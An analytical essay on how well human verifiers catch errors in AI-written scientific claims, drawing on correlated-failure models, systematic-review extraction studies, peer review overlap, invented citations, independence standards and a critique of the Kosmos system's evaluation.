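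Suppose that 12 of the 20 wrong claims are easy to catch and each verifier misses them 20% of the time, while the other 8 are harder and are missed 70% of the time. The overall miss rate is still 40%, and one verifier leaves an average of 2.4 easy errors and 5.6 hard ones. Because the remaining errors are mostly hard, a second verifier misses 55% of them. Two verifiers therefore leave 4.4 errors on average, and three leave 2.8. Separating the verifiers would not change this, although it might prevent further correlation from one person's verdict influencing another's.

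Differences in difficulty also undermine Condorcet's result that a large majority catches everything. Although the average detection rate in this example is 60%, a majority of a large group would miss nearly all of the 8 hard claims, because most people miss each of them. Majority voting leaves 7.4 errors with five verifiers, and the number rises back towards 8 as the group grows beyond seven. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate is also lowest with seven programs and higher for larger groups.

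Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how misleading the independence assumption can be when failures are rare. In one hypothetical population, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote of five programs cuts that rate by a factor of about a hundred, whereas the independence formula predicts a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of the predicted five. Eckhardt and Lee made up the difficulty distributions behind these numbers because they had no data.

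### How different methods can offset shared misses

The argument that correlation can't be negative assumes that all the verifiers come from the same population and work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989) drop that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If teams use different methods, what is difficult for one team may not be difficult for another, so several programs are less likely to fail together.

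Suppose the first verifier checks the 20 wrong claims by reading the cited papers, and the second by recalculating the numbers from the underlying data. The first misses 12 of the claims 20% of the time and the other 8 claims 70% of the time, as before. The second misses those 12 claims 60% of the time and the other 8 claims 10% of the time. Each misses 40% overall, but together they leave 12 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 2.0 errors. That is fewer than the 3.2 that two independent verifiers with the same miss rate would leave, because each catches most of the errors that the other tends to miss.

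*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extended the model to people looking for faults in a single program and illustrated it with an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained half of 88 computer science students to check code by reading it and the other half to test what the program did. They then planted eight faults of the kind that contractors had made in practice in each of two simulated signalling programs. Each method could reveal every fault. The analysis covers 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

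On average, a checker missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester missed 48.3%. Some faults were much harder for one group than the other. About 81% of checkers missed one fault that only 28% of testers missed, while 94% of testers missed another that only 15% of checkers missed. The students worked alone, so Littlewood and colleagues used the miss rate for each fault to calculate what different pairs would miss.

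| Pair | Faults missed by both | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One checker and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

The same-method pairs have correlations of about 0.26 and 0.29, close to the 0.3 used in the example. The mixed pair has a slightly negative correlation and misses the fewest faults. Two checkers would therefore have caught more faults if a tester had replaced one of them, even though testers are individually worse than checkers.

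With only 16 faults, the exact figures are uncertain. In the first program, the mixed pair's correlation was slightly positive, and the pair missed 19.9% of the faults, compared with 19.4% expected under independence. In the second, it missed 17.9%, compared with an expected 21.7%. The mixed pair did better than either same-method pair on both programs. The faults were in code and the participants were students, so the experiment supports *r* = 0.3 as a plausible value for scientific claims but does not measure it.

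Mixing methods may catch fewer errors than having two people use the better method if the other method is much weaker. Littlewood and colleagues prove that a mixed pair is better when two people using the first method would do exactly as well as two people using the second, provided that the methods differ at all in which faults they miss. An organisation could try to make the methods equally effective by giving the weaker one more time.

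### The THERP formulas for a second checker

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how often a second person will also miss a mistake that the first one missed. Their standard reference, Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983), sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP defines five levels of dependence between any two successive human actions. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second action fails if the first has failed.

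The table applies the formulas to a second verifier with an ordinary miss rate of *m* = 0.4, after the first verifier missed 8 errors.

| Dependence | Second verifier's miss rate on those errors | With *m* = 0.4 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *m* | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| Low | (1 + 19*m*) / 20 | 0.43 | 3.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*m*) / 7 | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| High | (1 + *m*) / 2 | 0.70 | 5.6 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 8.0 |

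*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) rewrites all five THERP equations as a single formula, *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*, in which *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When both verifiers have the same miss rate, *a* equals the correlation *r*. The running example's correlation of 0.3 therefore falls between moderate and high dependence, as do the two same-method pairs in the railway experiment.

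The effect of each level depends heavily on *m*. The handbook's users mostly deal with rare mistakes, such as an operator skipping a step once in a hundred times. At *m* = 0.01, even low dependence makes the second failure about six times as likely. At *m* = 0.4, it raises the miss rate only from 40% to 43%, so a fact-checking organisation has little reason to worry about low dependence but good reason to worry about high dependence.

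Analysts use judgment to choose a level of dependence. In a companion guide, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) advise them to consider first whether two actions are completely unrelated or whether one causes the other. For cases in between, the analyst picks low dependence if the relationship is much closer to zero dependence and high dependence if it is very close to complete dependence. Bell and Swain offer no fixed rules and insist on a detailed study of each situation.

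According to Yang and Park, the handbook also gives no documented basis for the values of *a* and recommends revising them when data become available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate *a* from student operators' errors on a nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate was based on only one or two occasions when both actions failed, and the same student performed both, so the results provide little evidence about a second verifier.

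Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the formulas don't consistently cover the possible range of dependence. Complete dependence, for example, is impossible if the second verifier misses fewer errors than the first. If the first misses 8 of the 20 errors and the second misses only 4, the second must have caught at least 4 of the 8 that the first missed. The formulas also don't allow dependence below zero, so they can't represent a pair like the checker and the tester, who did slightly better together than independence would predict.

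### The effective number of votes

Another way to express correlation is to ask how many independent verifiers a group is worth. The usual formula, which comes from survey sampling, is

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If each of *k* independent verifiers misses a claim with probability *m*, the share who miss it has variance *m*(1 − *m*)/*k*. A correlation of *r* between any two verifiers' misses multiplies that variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, which has the same effect as using fewer independent verifiers. At *r* = 0.3, three verifiers are worth 1.9 independent ones, and ten are worth 2.7. Adding more verifiers never raises this number above 1/*r*, or about 3.3.

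*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) applies the formula to computer programs that mark a language model's answers to mathematics problems. The model answered each problem eight times. Errors in marking those eight answers had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight markings gave only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin also cites a study in which a panel of nine AI judges gave about as much information as two independent votes. Neither result comes from human verifiers, and Xin notes that the correlation of 0.53 may arise partly because some problems are harder than others.

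The effective number describes how precise an average of the verdicts is, so it is useful when an organisation pools many ratings into a score. It doesn't measure how good the verdicts are. Three independent verifiers who each miss 90% of errors have an effective number of three, but together they miss 73% of errors even under the any-flag rule.

The effective number of votes also cannot replace *k* in the any-flag formula. Ten verifiers with *r* = 0.3 are worth 2.7 votes. Substituting 2.7 for *k* gives 20 × 0.4<sup>2.7</sup> ≈ 1.7 missed errors, but the beta-binomial model gives only 0.8.

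The same correlation can leave many more errors if difficulty is spread differently across the claims. Suppose that nobody can catch one-sixth of the wrong claims, perhaps because the evidence against them is unpublished, and that each verifier misses 28% of the rest. The overall miss rate is still 40% and *r* is still 0.3, so two verifiers leave 4.6 errors, as in the beta-binomial model. But ten verifiers leave 3.3, and adding more would not reduce that. Eckhardt and Lee had similar doubts about describing joint failures with a single correlation coefficient, so they worked with the whole distribution of difficulty.

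An organisation that checks only in pairs could never tell which of these two situations it is in. A third verifier would help a little, since three people miss 3.1 errors on average in the beta-binomial case and 3.7 when some claims are uncatchable, but a difference that small cannot be seen in one report with 20 errors.

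## What happened when a second or third person checked

Researchers have tested the value of a second checker most directly in systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the studies on a question, usually a medical one. A review team screens the abstracts from a database search and discards those that don't fit the question. It then copies the figures it needs from each remaining study, a step called data extraction. Teams often assign two people to each step.

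### One screener or two

A second person helped a great deal with screening. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues assigned 100 abstracts to each of 280 volunteers from 60 countries. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts, and the researchers compared these decisions with the studies included in two published reviews.

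Discarding a relevant study is equivalent to passing a wrong claim, since nobody on the team will look at the study again. Keeping an irrelevant one is like a false alarm, which wastes time but does no lasting harm. The table's last column shows how two screeners would have performed if their mistakes had been unrelated and one vote had been enough to keep an abstract.

| | One screener | Two screeners | Two, if independent |
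|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies missed | 13.4% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Irrelevant studies kept | 20.8% | 31.3% | 37.3% |

The second screener removed about four-fifths of the misses. The estimated correlation between two screeners' misses is only about 0.06, although the margin of error on the 2.5% allows anything from zero to about 0.27. Most of these misses were probably lapses of attention, which a different person is unlikely to repeat on the same abstract. False alarms had a correlation of about 0.36, so some irrelevant abstracts must have looked relevant to many people.

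Waffenschmidt (2019) also found that one screener misses substantially more studies than two. But in four screenings by experienced people, the missed studies made little or no difference to the combined results. Waffenschmidt accepts a single experienced screener when a review has to be done quickly.

Abstract screening is unusually well suited to adding more checkers because the abstract is short, the criteria are written down, and each checker has everything needed to decide. Data extraction is a closer comparison to checking an AI-written claim, since both require finding the evidence first.

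### Two extractors, or one extractor and a checker

Most extraction studies test a narrower question, because both of the arrangements they compare use two people. In *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues compared two pairs of people extracting data from 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. In one pair, each person extracted the data separately, and the two then settled their differences. In the other pair, one person extracted the data and the second checked the result. The paper calls this second arrangement "single" extraction, even though it involves two people. The study therefore measures the benefit of having the second person work without seeing the first one's answers.

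In results published in 2006, the extractor and checker made more errors than the two separate extractors, with a relative difference of 21.7%. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) calls this figure a "risk difference" in its text, which would normally mean 21.7 percentage points, but a "relative difference" in the key to its table.

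The figures for each type of error show that the table is right. Mathes and colleagues give a difference of 52.9% for inaccurate values and 6.6% for omissions. Differences in percentage points would add up to the total, and these clearly don't. Relative differences average out instead, and 21.7% lies between the two. So for every 100 errors that the separate extractors made, the extractor and checker made about 122. (Mathes and colleagues had one person extract their own data and another verify it. The label is correct in the table and wrong in the sentence describing it.)

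Separate extraction took 49 minutes longer per trial. The other method took 36.1% less time, so the averages must have been roughly 136 and 87 minutes. The extra accuracy made little difference in the six meta-analyses, which pooled results across trials. Neither method's estimates differed significantly from the reference data in any of them, even though the two pairs' finished data had an agreement rate of only 28%.

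With four people and one topic, the study could easily have reflected the abilities of those particular people. Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, planned a larger randomised trial to address this. It eventually included 26 pairs, each with one more experienced and one less experienced member. Every pair worked on six articles, two by each of three methods:

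- Both members extracted the data separately and then resolved their differences.
- The less experienced member extracted the data and the more experienced one checked it.
- They did the same with software that links each extracted item to the passage it came from.

The error rates were 15% for separate extraction, 16% for ordinary checking and 17% for checking with the software. Separate extraction took about 66 minutes longer per article than ordinary checking. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues report in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy* that the forms had a median of 121 items. The extra hour therefore prevented about one error per article. Their earlier summary of the trial gives an error rate of 17% for both methods and a time difference of 52 minutes.

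The benefit of separate work was therefore much smaller than in the melatonin study, possibly because the checker in this trial was always the more experienced member. But experience may not matter much. Mathes and colleagues describe another study in which people with little, moderate and substantial experience all had error rates of about a quarter, although the experienced ones were faster.

About one item in six was still wrong after two people had worked on it, whichever method they used. The trial therefore gives no reason to expect two careful people to catch nearly every error, even with the article in front of them.

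### Before and after a second look

*Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the second person's contribution more directly, by counting errors before and after a cross-check. A hundred people extracted data on harmful side effects from randomised trials. The preprint (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes them as postgraduate students in their second year or later.

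Cross-checking reduced the error rate per trial from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug trials and from 59.90% to 39.54% for trials of other treatments, removing about a third of the errors in each group. The second verifier in the running example did better, catching 42% of what the first had missed even with a correlation of 0.3. Tang and colleagues suggest adding a third extractor, but they did not test one.

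Two people can both miss simple errors. Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared their own review of two hip-fracture operations with one published in the *BMJ* and one by Cochrane. Both of the other teams had reported using double extraction. Between 8% and 17% of the values were wrong, depending on the outcome and the review.

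The *BMJ* review swapped the sizes of two groups in one trial, listing 91 patients in the group of 89 and 89 in the group of 91. Another trial reported seven deaths without giving the number in each group, but the review listed three in one group and four in the other. A checker who confirmed only the total would have passed both numbers.

Most of the combined results barely changed, as in the melatonin study, but one changed substantially. Carroll and colleagues estimated that patients were about a third as likely to need a repeat operation over 13 years after a total hip replacement as after a partial one (relative risk 0.33, confidence interval 0.17 to 0.64). In the *BMJ* review, the relative risk was 0.47 (0.22 to 1.01), which makes the benefit borderline. Much of the gap came from different decisions about what to count.

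One wrong value may hardly change the result of a meta-analysis, because it is averaged with many others. In one set of reviews that Mathes and colleagues describe, half contained data-handling errors, all of which changed the summary results but none of which changed the conclusions. This is less reassuring for AI-written text, because a reader may rely on a single sentence, and if it is wrong, no averaging reduces the error.

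*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to human checking of machine-written claims. It compared two processes side by side in six systematic reviews that were already under way. In one, versions of the language model Claude extracted the data and a human verified them. In the other, humans did all the work. People who didn't know which process had produced an answer judged the differences.

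Across 9,341 data items from 63 studies, the AI system with a human verifier was 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for humans alone. Using AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Major errors affected 2.5% of items with AI and 2.7% without it, and missing items were the most common fault with both methods.

So one person checking an AI system's work can match an ordinary human process, at least for filling in a form from a known paper. But these error rates are for the finished data and don't measure what share of the AI system's mistakes the person caught. A 9.0% error rate could come from an accurate system with a weak verifier or from a weaker system with a good one. The Claude versions date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may make fewer or different mistakes.

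### How much peer reviewers overlap

Peer reviewers choose which parts of a paper to criticise, so a second reviewer may raise entirely different problems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured how often reviewers of the same paper make the same point. They split the published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, into individual criticisms. They also had AI systems review the papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating the 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

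On average, 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms were similar to one in another human's review, meaning that both objected to the same part of the paper for the same reason. Yet Kim and colleagues also report a 3.1% overlap between human reviewers (3.4% in their detailed results).

The two percentages have different denominators. Suppose two reviewers make eight criticisms each, and two criticisms appear in both reviews. Then 2 of 8, or 25%, of each reviewer's criticisms have a match. But there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs with one criticism from each review, and only 2 of them, or 3.1%, match. If the reviews were twice as long and a quarter of the criticisms still matched, the second figure would fall by half. The 25.8% is therefore more useful to an editor who wants to know how much a second reviewer repeats the first.

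Both figures depend on an AI model, which did the matching because there were 65,704 pairs. When the researchers tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled, it correctly identified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. At those rates, if only about 3% of pairs are similar, roughly half of the matches the model reports will be false. Kim and colleagues corrected for this statistically, so the low overlap depends heavily on error rates estimated from a small sample.

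Taken at face value, the 25.8% is also a rough estimate of the share of problems that one reviewer notices. If reviewers raised problems independently of each other, a second reviewer would be as likely to raise a problem the first had raised as any other problem. One reviewer would then raise about a quarter of all the problems, and three would together raise about 59%. The real shares are probably lower, because problems that one reviewer noticed are likely to be easier to spot than the rest. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found a similar share, about 30%, of the major errors planted in their manuscripts.

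This comparison has limits, because a criticism doesn't always identify an error. One reviewer in the collection asked the researchers to mention a rival method. Reviewers may also notice a problem and decide it isn't worth raising, which a verifier with a list of claims can't do.

More reviewers also bring more mistaken objections. The scientists judged 92.3% of criticisms correct when they came from the reviewer they rated best on each paper, but only 79.1% when they came from the one they rated worst. Someone has to sort through the extra objections before they are of any use. (AI reviewers overlapped with each other far more than humans did.)

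Whole panels of reviewers also reach different verdicts. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees separately judged about a tenth of the submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### Invented citations that reviewers passed

In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, although each paper had at least three reviewers. GPTZero sells a tool for detecting such citations, so it has a commercial interest in finding them, but anyone can check an individual case by searching for the reference.

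GPTZero's finding shows that some invented citations got past every reviewer of a paper, although looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks. It doesn't show what share of invented citations reviewers missed, because GPTZero examined only accepted papers and so didn't count any that reviewers had noticed in papers the conference rejected.

Hardly anyone probably looked up the invented references. NeurIPS did not assign reviewers to check each reference, and a plausible title with plausible names gives a reader little reason to do so. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of looking up any given reference and recognises every invented one they look up. Four reviewers working separately would still miss about 92% of the invented references. One person who looks up every reference and recognises 95% of the invented ones would miss only 5%.

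In the screening trial, by contrast, every volunteer had to give an answer for every abstract, and adding a second volunteer removed most of the misses. Extra people help most with questions that each of them has to answer. An organisation worried about invented citations would do better to assign one person to look up every reference than to add a fifth general reviewer.

The same reasoning applies to harder checks, although the advantage is smaller. Assigning someone to trace every number in a report ensures that somebody opens the sources, which is the only way to discover that a real value describes the wrong quantity. The checker may still miss the error.

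### Agreement and accuracy

Organisations often judge checkers by how often they agree, since measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right answers. Simple percentages can be misleading, because two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

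Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, given how often each uses each verdict.

The running example shows that kappa is a poor measure of how many errors a pair of verifiers misses. Each verifier flags about 21 of the 200 claims, 12 of which are actually wrong. If the verifiers work independently, they agree on about 87% of the claims. Two people who each flagged 21 claims at random would agree on about 81%, so kappa is only about 0.29, which counts as "fair" on a common scale. If the second verifier gives exactly the same verdicts as the first, kappa rises to 1, but the pair misses 8 errors instead of 3.2.

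Of two equally accurate candidates for second verifier, the one who agrees less with the first verifier adds more. But if the second verifier flagged 21 claims at random, kappa would be zero and the pair would still miss about 7 errors. Kappa alone therefore doesn't show whether a pair disagrees because each member catches errors the other misses or because one of them is guessing.

Kappa can also be low when percentage agreement is high. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists separately rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28. Most criticisms were correct, so kappa's formula puts chance agreement at about 80%, only about six points below the observed agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.82, or "almost perfect". Both statistics use the same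 verdicts, and neither measures whether the scientists were right.

The problem is more extreme when people search for something rare. In *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews*, four people screened 22,571 records, two to each record. At least one screener marked each of 301 records as potentially relevant. The screeners therefore agreed on at least 98.7% of the records, simply because so few looked relevant. Kappa for the different pairs ranged from "moderate" to above 0.8. To find out how accurate the screeners were, the researchers had to obtain the full reports and have two other people assess them.

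Checkers can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. In Gartlehner and colleagues' test of AI extraction, the AI-assisted and human answers differed on 22.8% of items, but only 9.0% of the AI-assisted answers and 11.0% of the human ones were wrong. Errors could therefore explain disagreements on at most 20% of items, so in at least some cases both answers must have been acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues found many such cases in the hip-fracture reviews. In one trial, three patients given a partial replacement had already had a repeat operation and three more were waiting for one. The Cochrane review counted three operations in that group, while the other two reviews counted six. Both figures are defensible if the review states what it counted. Across the three outcomes, choices of this kind accounted for up to 42% of the values in a review, while outright errors accounted for no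 more than 17%. An adjudicator who treats every disagreement as a mistake would miss the need for a clearer definition.

More experience may increase agreement without reducing errors. In one study that Mathes and colleagues describe, experienced methodologists agreed with each other on 61% of trials and PhD students on 46%, but in the separate comparison by level of experience, error rates hardly differed. The tasks differed, so this is only weak evidence, but people with similar training may learn to make the same choices as well as to avoid mistakes.

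Huang and colleagues point out that many recent datasets for testing AI fact-checkers rely on one or two experts per item and treat agreement between annotators as a sign that the labels are correct. But two annotators with the same blind spot will agree on the wrong label. Their recheck of SciFact showed that wrong labels do get into such datasets. An AI checker then loses a point for correctly judging a mislabelled claim.

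### Professional and lay fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers don't always agree. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared the verdicts of two American services that check politicians' statements, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in between, with labels such as "half true" and "mostly false".

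Many faulty AI-written claims are of this in-between kind, with one wrong element in an otherwise correct sentence. Huang and colleagues fail the whole sentence if any element is wrong. This strict rule should reduce such disagreements because verifiers no longer have to decide how false a sentence is, although they still have to notice the wrong element.

Groups of ordinary people can sometimes stand in for professionals. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fact-checkers to research 207 news articles. They also asked 1,128 Americans to rate the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups matched the professionals' average about as closely as the professionals' ratings matched each other.

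The comparison was with the judgments of professionals, who did not agree perfectly among themselves. It also involved news, where a headline and general knowledge can be enough to raise suspicion. Averaging people's judgments cancels out individual quirks, but it can't supply evidence that nobody in the group has seen. However many people read the sentence about students' emotions, none of them could tell that it misused the figure 0.798 unless they opened the study.

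## Independence from the author

The first person to check an AI-written claim is usually the one who asked for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires authors to review what an AI system writes for them, but even careful people are poor at finding their own mistakes.

### Why authors miss their own errors

Writers tend to read what they meant to say instead of what is on the page. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, found that students were worse at finding errors in their own essays than in other students' essays.

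Misunderstandings are even harder for an author to catch, because an author who has misread a study will check the sentence against the same misreading and pass it. In 1984 David Woods analysed how experienced crews handled simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants. James Reason recounts in *Human Error* (1990) that the crews noticed about half of the actions they had carried out wrongly but none of their misdiagnoses of the plant's state, which were discovered only when someone new to the situation looked.

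People are also less critical of an argument when they know it is theirs. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked people to solve short logic problems and give their reasons. They then showed each participant several arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one was the participant's own, unchanged. Among those who didn't notice the trick, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when their answer had been wrong. The people who did notice may have thought harder about their original answers, so the percentages are probably too high for people in general.

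These studies did not involve AI-written text. Someone who prompts an AI system has not composed each sentence, so they may notice errors more easily than a writer would. However, they often believed the claim before the system wrote it. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University's School of Nursing, explains in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that invented references arise when an author states a fact and asks the AI for a citation. Such an author does not doubt the fact and may only check briefly whether the reference seems to fit.

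### The reference that Maxim Topaz missed

This happened to Topaz himself. He told the story to Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese newspaper interview whose title asks whether AI is causing a crisis in biomedical research. He had used an AI chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Because he knew that such tools invent things, he made a point of checking all the references. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor questioned one of them. The chatbot had slipped in a paper that did not exist. (According to CBS News, the reference also got through several layers of peer review, which Topaz doesn't mention in the interview.)

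Topaz doesn't explain how his check failed. The chatbot may have added the reference after he checked the list, which authors can prevent by checking the final version and not letting an AI tool edit it afterwards. Or he may have seen the reference and noticed nothing wrong. Invented references often name real, well-known researchers and have a suitable topic and a plausible date, so an author who knows the field may find them more convincing than an outsider would. An author also expects the list to be their own work, whereas an editor has no reason to assume that every entry belongs there.

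The experience led Topaz to organise an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. His team looked up 97.1 million references in four databases and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers, according to ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026). The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

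Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two invented references, and Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes by authors who had not checked an AI tool's output. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, says the publisher does not automatically treat an invented reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

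The audit doesn't measure how often authors miss invented references, because it counts only those that reached print, and some of these came from businesses that sell ready-made papers. But each one got past an author who was responsible for it.

### What established standards require

Other professions decided long ago that the person responsible for a piece of work should not be the only one to check it, and they have written down what separation means. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, divides independence into three parts:

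- *Technical independence*: the verifiers took no part in developing the system. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can.
- *Managerial independence*: a separate organisation runs the check, decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
- *Financial independence*: someone other than the developers controls the budget, so the developers can't stop an awkward check by cutting off the money.

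A check can have any of these kinds of independence without the others. A university scientist whom a company hires to test its product may be technically independent but financially dependent. The standard's strictest arrangement, called classical, requires all three. The standard allows verifiers to share the developers' tools when separate ones would cost too much, but they must first test the shared tools for faults that could hide faults in the product.

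ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that inspect products and installations, classifies inspection bodies by their ties to the items they inspect. In the 2012 edition, a Type A body is a third party with no role in designing, making, supplying, owning or using the items. A Type B body is a separate department that inspects only for its parent organisation. A Type C body may belong to a company that makes or supplies the items, and may also inspect for outside customers, provided that it keeps inspection separate from that other work. Even then, the person who made an item may not inspect it, with a narrow exception where regulations allow it.

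By analogy, a research institute's own fact-checking desk could qualify as Type B if the desk's staff never write the reports. An AI company that evaluates its own product for prospective buyers could be Type C at best. The two types differ in how separate the checker is from the author, and knowing which one applies helps a reader decide how much to rely on the verdict.

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if no outside influence affects their judgment, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would have no good reason to doubt that. Auditors need both because people who rely on the accounts can't directly check whether the auditor's judgment was influenced. Verifiers of scientific claims need both for the same reason. A verifier who owns shares in the AI company may judge every claim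 honestly, but readers have no way to know.

Some experimental evidence suggests that these arrangements change verdicts. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory met a pollution limit when it did not. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pay, and a factory facing a fine has more at stake than most authors. But the old system badly distorted the measurements, even though measuring smoke from a chimney leaves less room for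 judgment than deciding whether a study supports a sentence.

For machine-written science, the standards suggest five questions about any verifier:

- Who chose them, who pays them and who can overrule them?
- Who picked the claims they checked?
- Did they prompt the AI system or edit its text?
- Do they gain if the claims are right?
- Can they publish a negative verdict?

### The Kosmos evaluation

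Kosmos is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research question, spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers, and writes up what it finds. Its maker, Edison Scientific, launched it in November 2025. Edison is a commercial spinout of the non-profit FutureHouse, and the same two people were to run both organisations at first, according to FutureHouse's *Announcing Edison Scientific*.

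*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that "independent scientists" found 79.4% of 102 statements in three AI-generated reports accurate. The paper gives percentages for each kind of statement, and only one set of whole-number counts fits them all.

| Kind of statement | What the evaluator had to do | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analyse the same data and compare results | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
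| Literature | Look for support in published papers | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis | Decide whether the inference was reasonable | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

Because there are so few statements, the range of uncertainty from chance alone is about 71% to 86% for the overall figure and about 36% to 77% for the synthesis figure.

The evaluation's best feature was that the organisers withheld the code and citations behind each statement, so evaluators had to do their own analysis or find their own papers. One statement was that levels of carnosine, a small molecule, had a very strong negative correlation with the proportion of certain fats in the brains of mice kept at normal temperature. The evaluator found only a weak, non-significant correlation (p ≈ 0.3) and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. If the mix-up was in the code, anyone who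 reran it would have got the same wrong answer.

Elsewhere in the paper, the separation is weaker. To confirm two of Kosmos's discoveries, the researchers gave the claims to Edison's own data analysis agent, a component of Kosmos, and ran it five times on the original data. All five runs supported each claim. The paper describes these runs as independent, but they used the same tool as the original analysis and could have repeated its faults. (The researchers also tried other datasets, which is a better test, although the same agent analysed those too.)

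The evaluators also saw the author's case, because they read the Kosmos report, including its figures, for context before judging statements from it. For synthesis statements, their instructions told them to assume that the findings supplied as context were correct and not to analyse any data. The 57.9% is therefore the share of synthesis statements whose reasoning was judged sensible, assuming the findings were right. If each inference rests on one data finding, and 85.5% of those findings are correct whether or not the reasoning is, only about half of the synthesis statements (0.855 × 0.579) would have both a correct basis and reasonable logic.

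The instructions were lenient in other ways. An evaluator could mark a literature statement as supported if some parts were supported and others were inconclusive. Huang and colleagues would count such a sentence as unsupported, so the 82.1% cannot be compared with their results. A data analysis did not have to reproduce the exact numbers, only the central idea.

Evaluators could also answer "unsure". The organisers reviewed those answers, and if they thought the statement was unclear or lacked information, they clarified it or added details and asked the same evaluator for a definite verdict. This is a reasonable way to check the underlying claim, but the evaluator then judged a clearer or more complete statement than the one Kosmos wrote, which is the one a customer would read. The paper doesn't report how many statements were handled this way. If ten of the 81 accurate statements had needed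 such help, only 71 of the 102, or about 70%, would have been accurate as written. Some clarified statements may have been refuted, which would make the effect smaller.

According to the list of contributions, two Edison staff, Benjamin Chang and Jon Laurent, coordinated the experts, so they probably recruited them too. Chang also led the evaluation of the system's performance. Edison therefore organised the choice of statements, the instructions and the handling of doubtful answers. It told evaluators that their statements were a random sample, but the paper calls the three reports representative without explaining how the researchers chose them.

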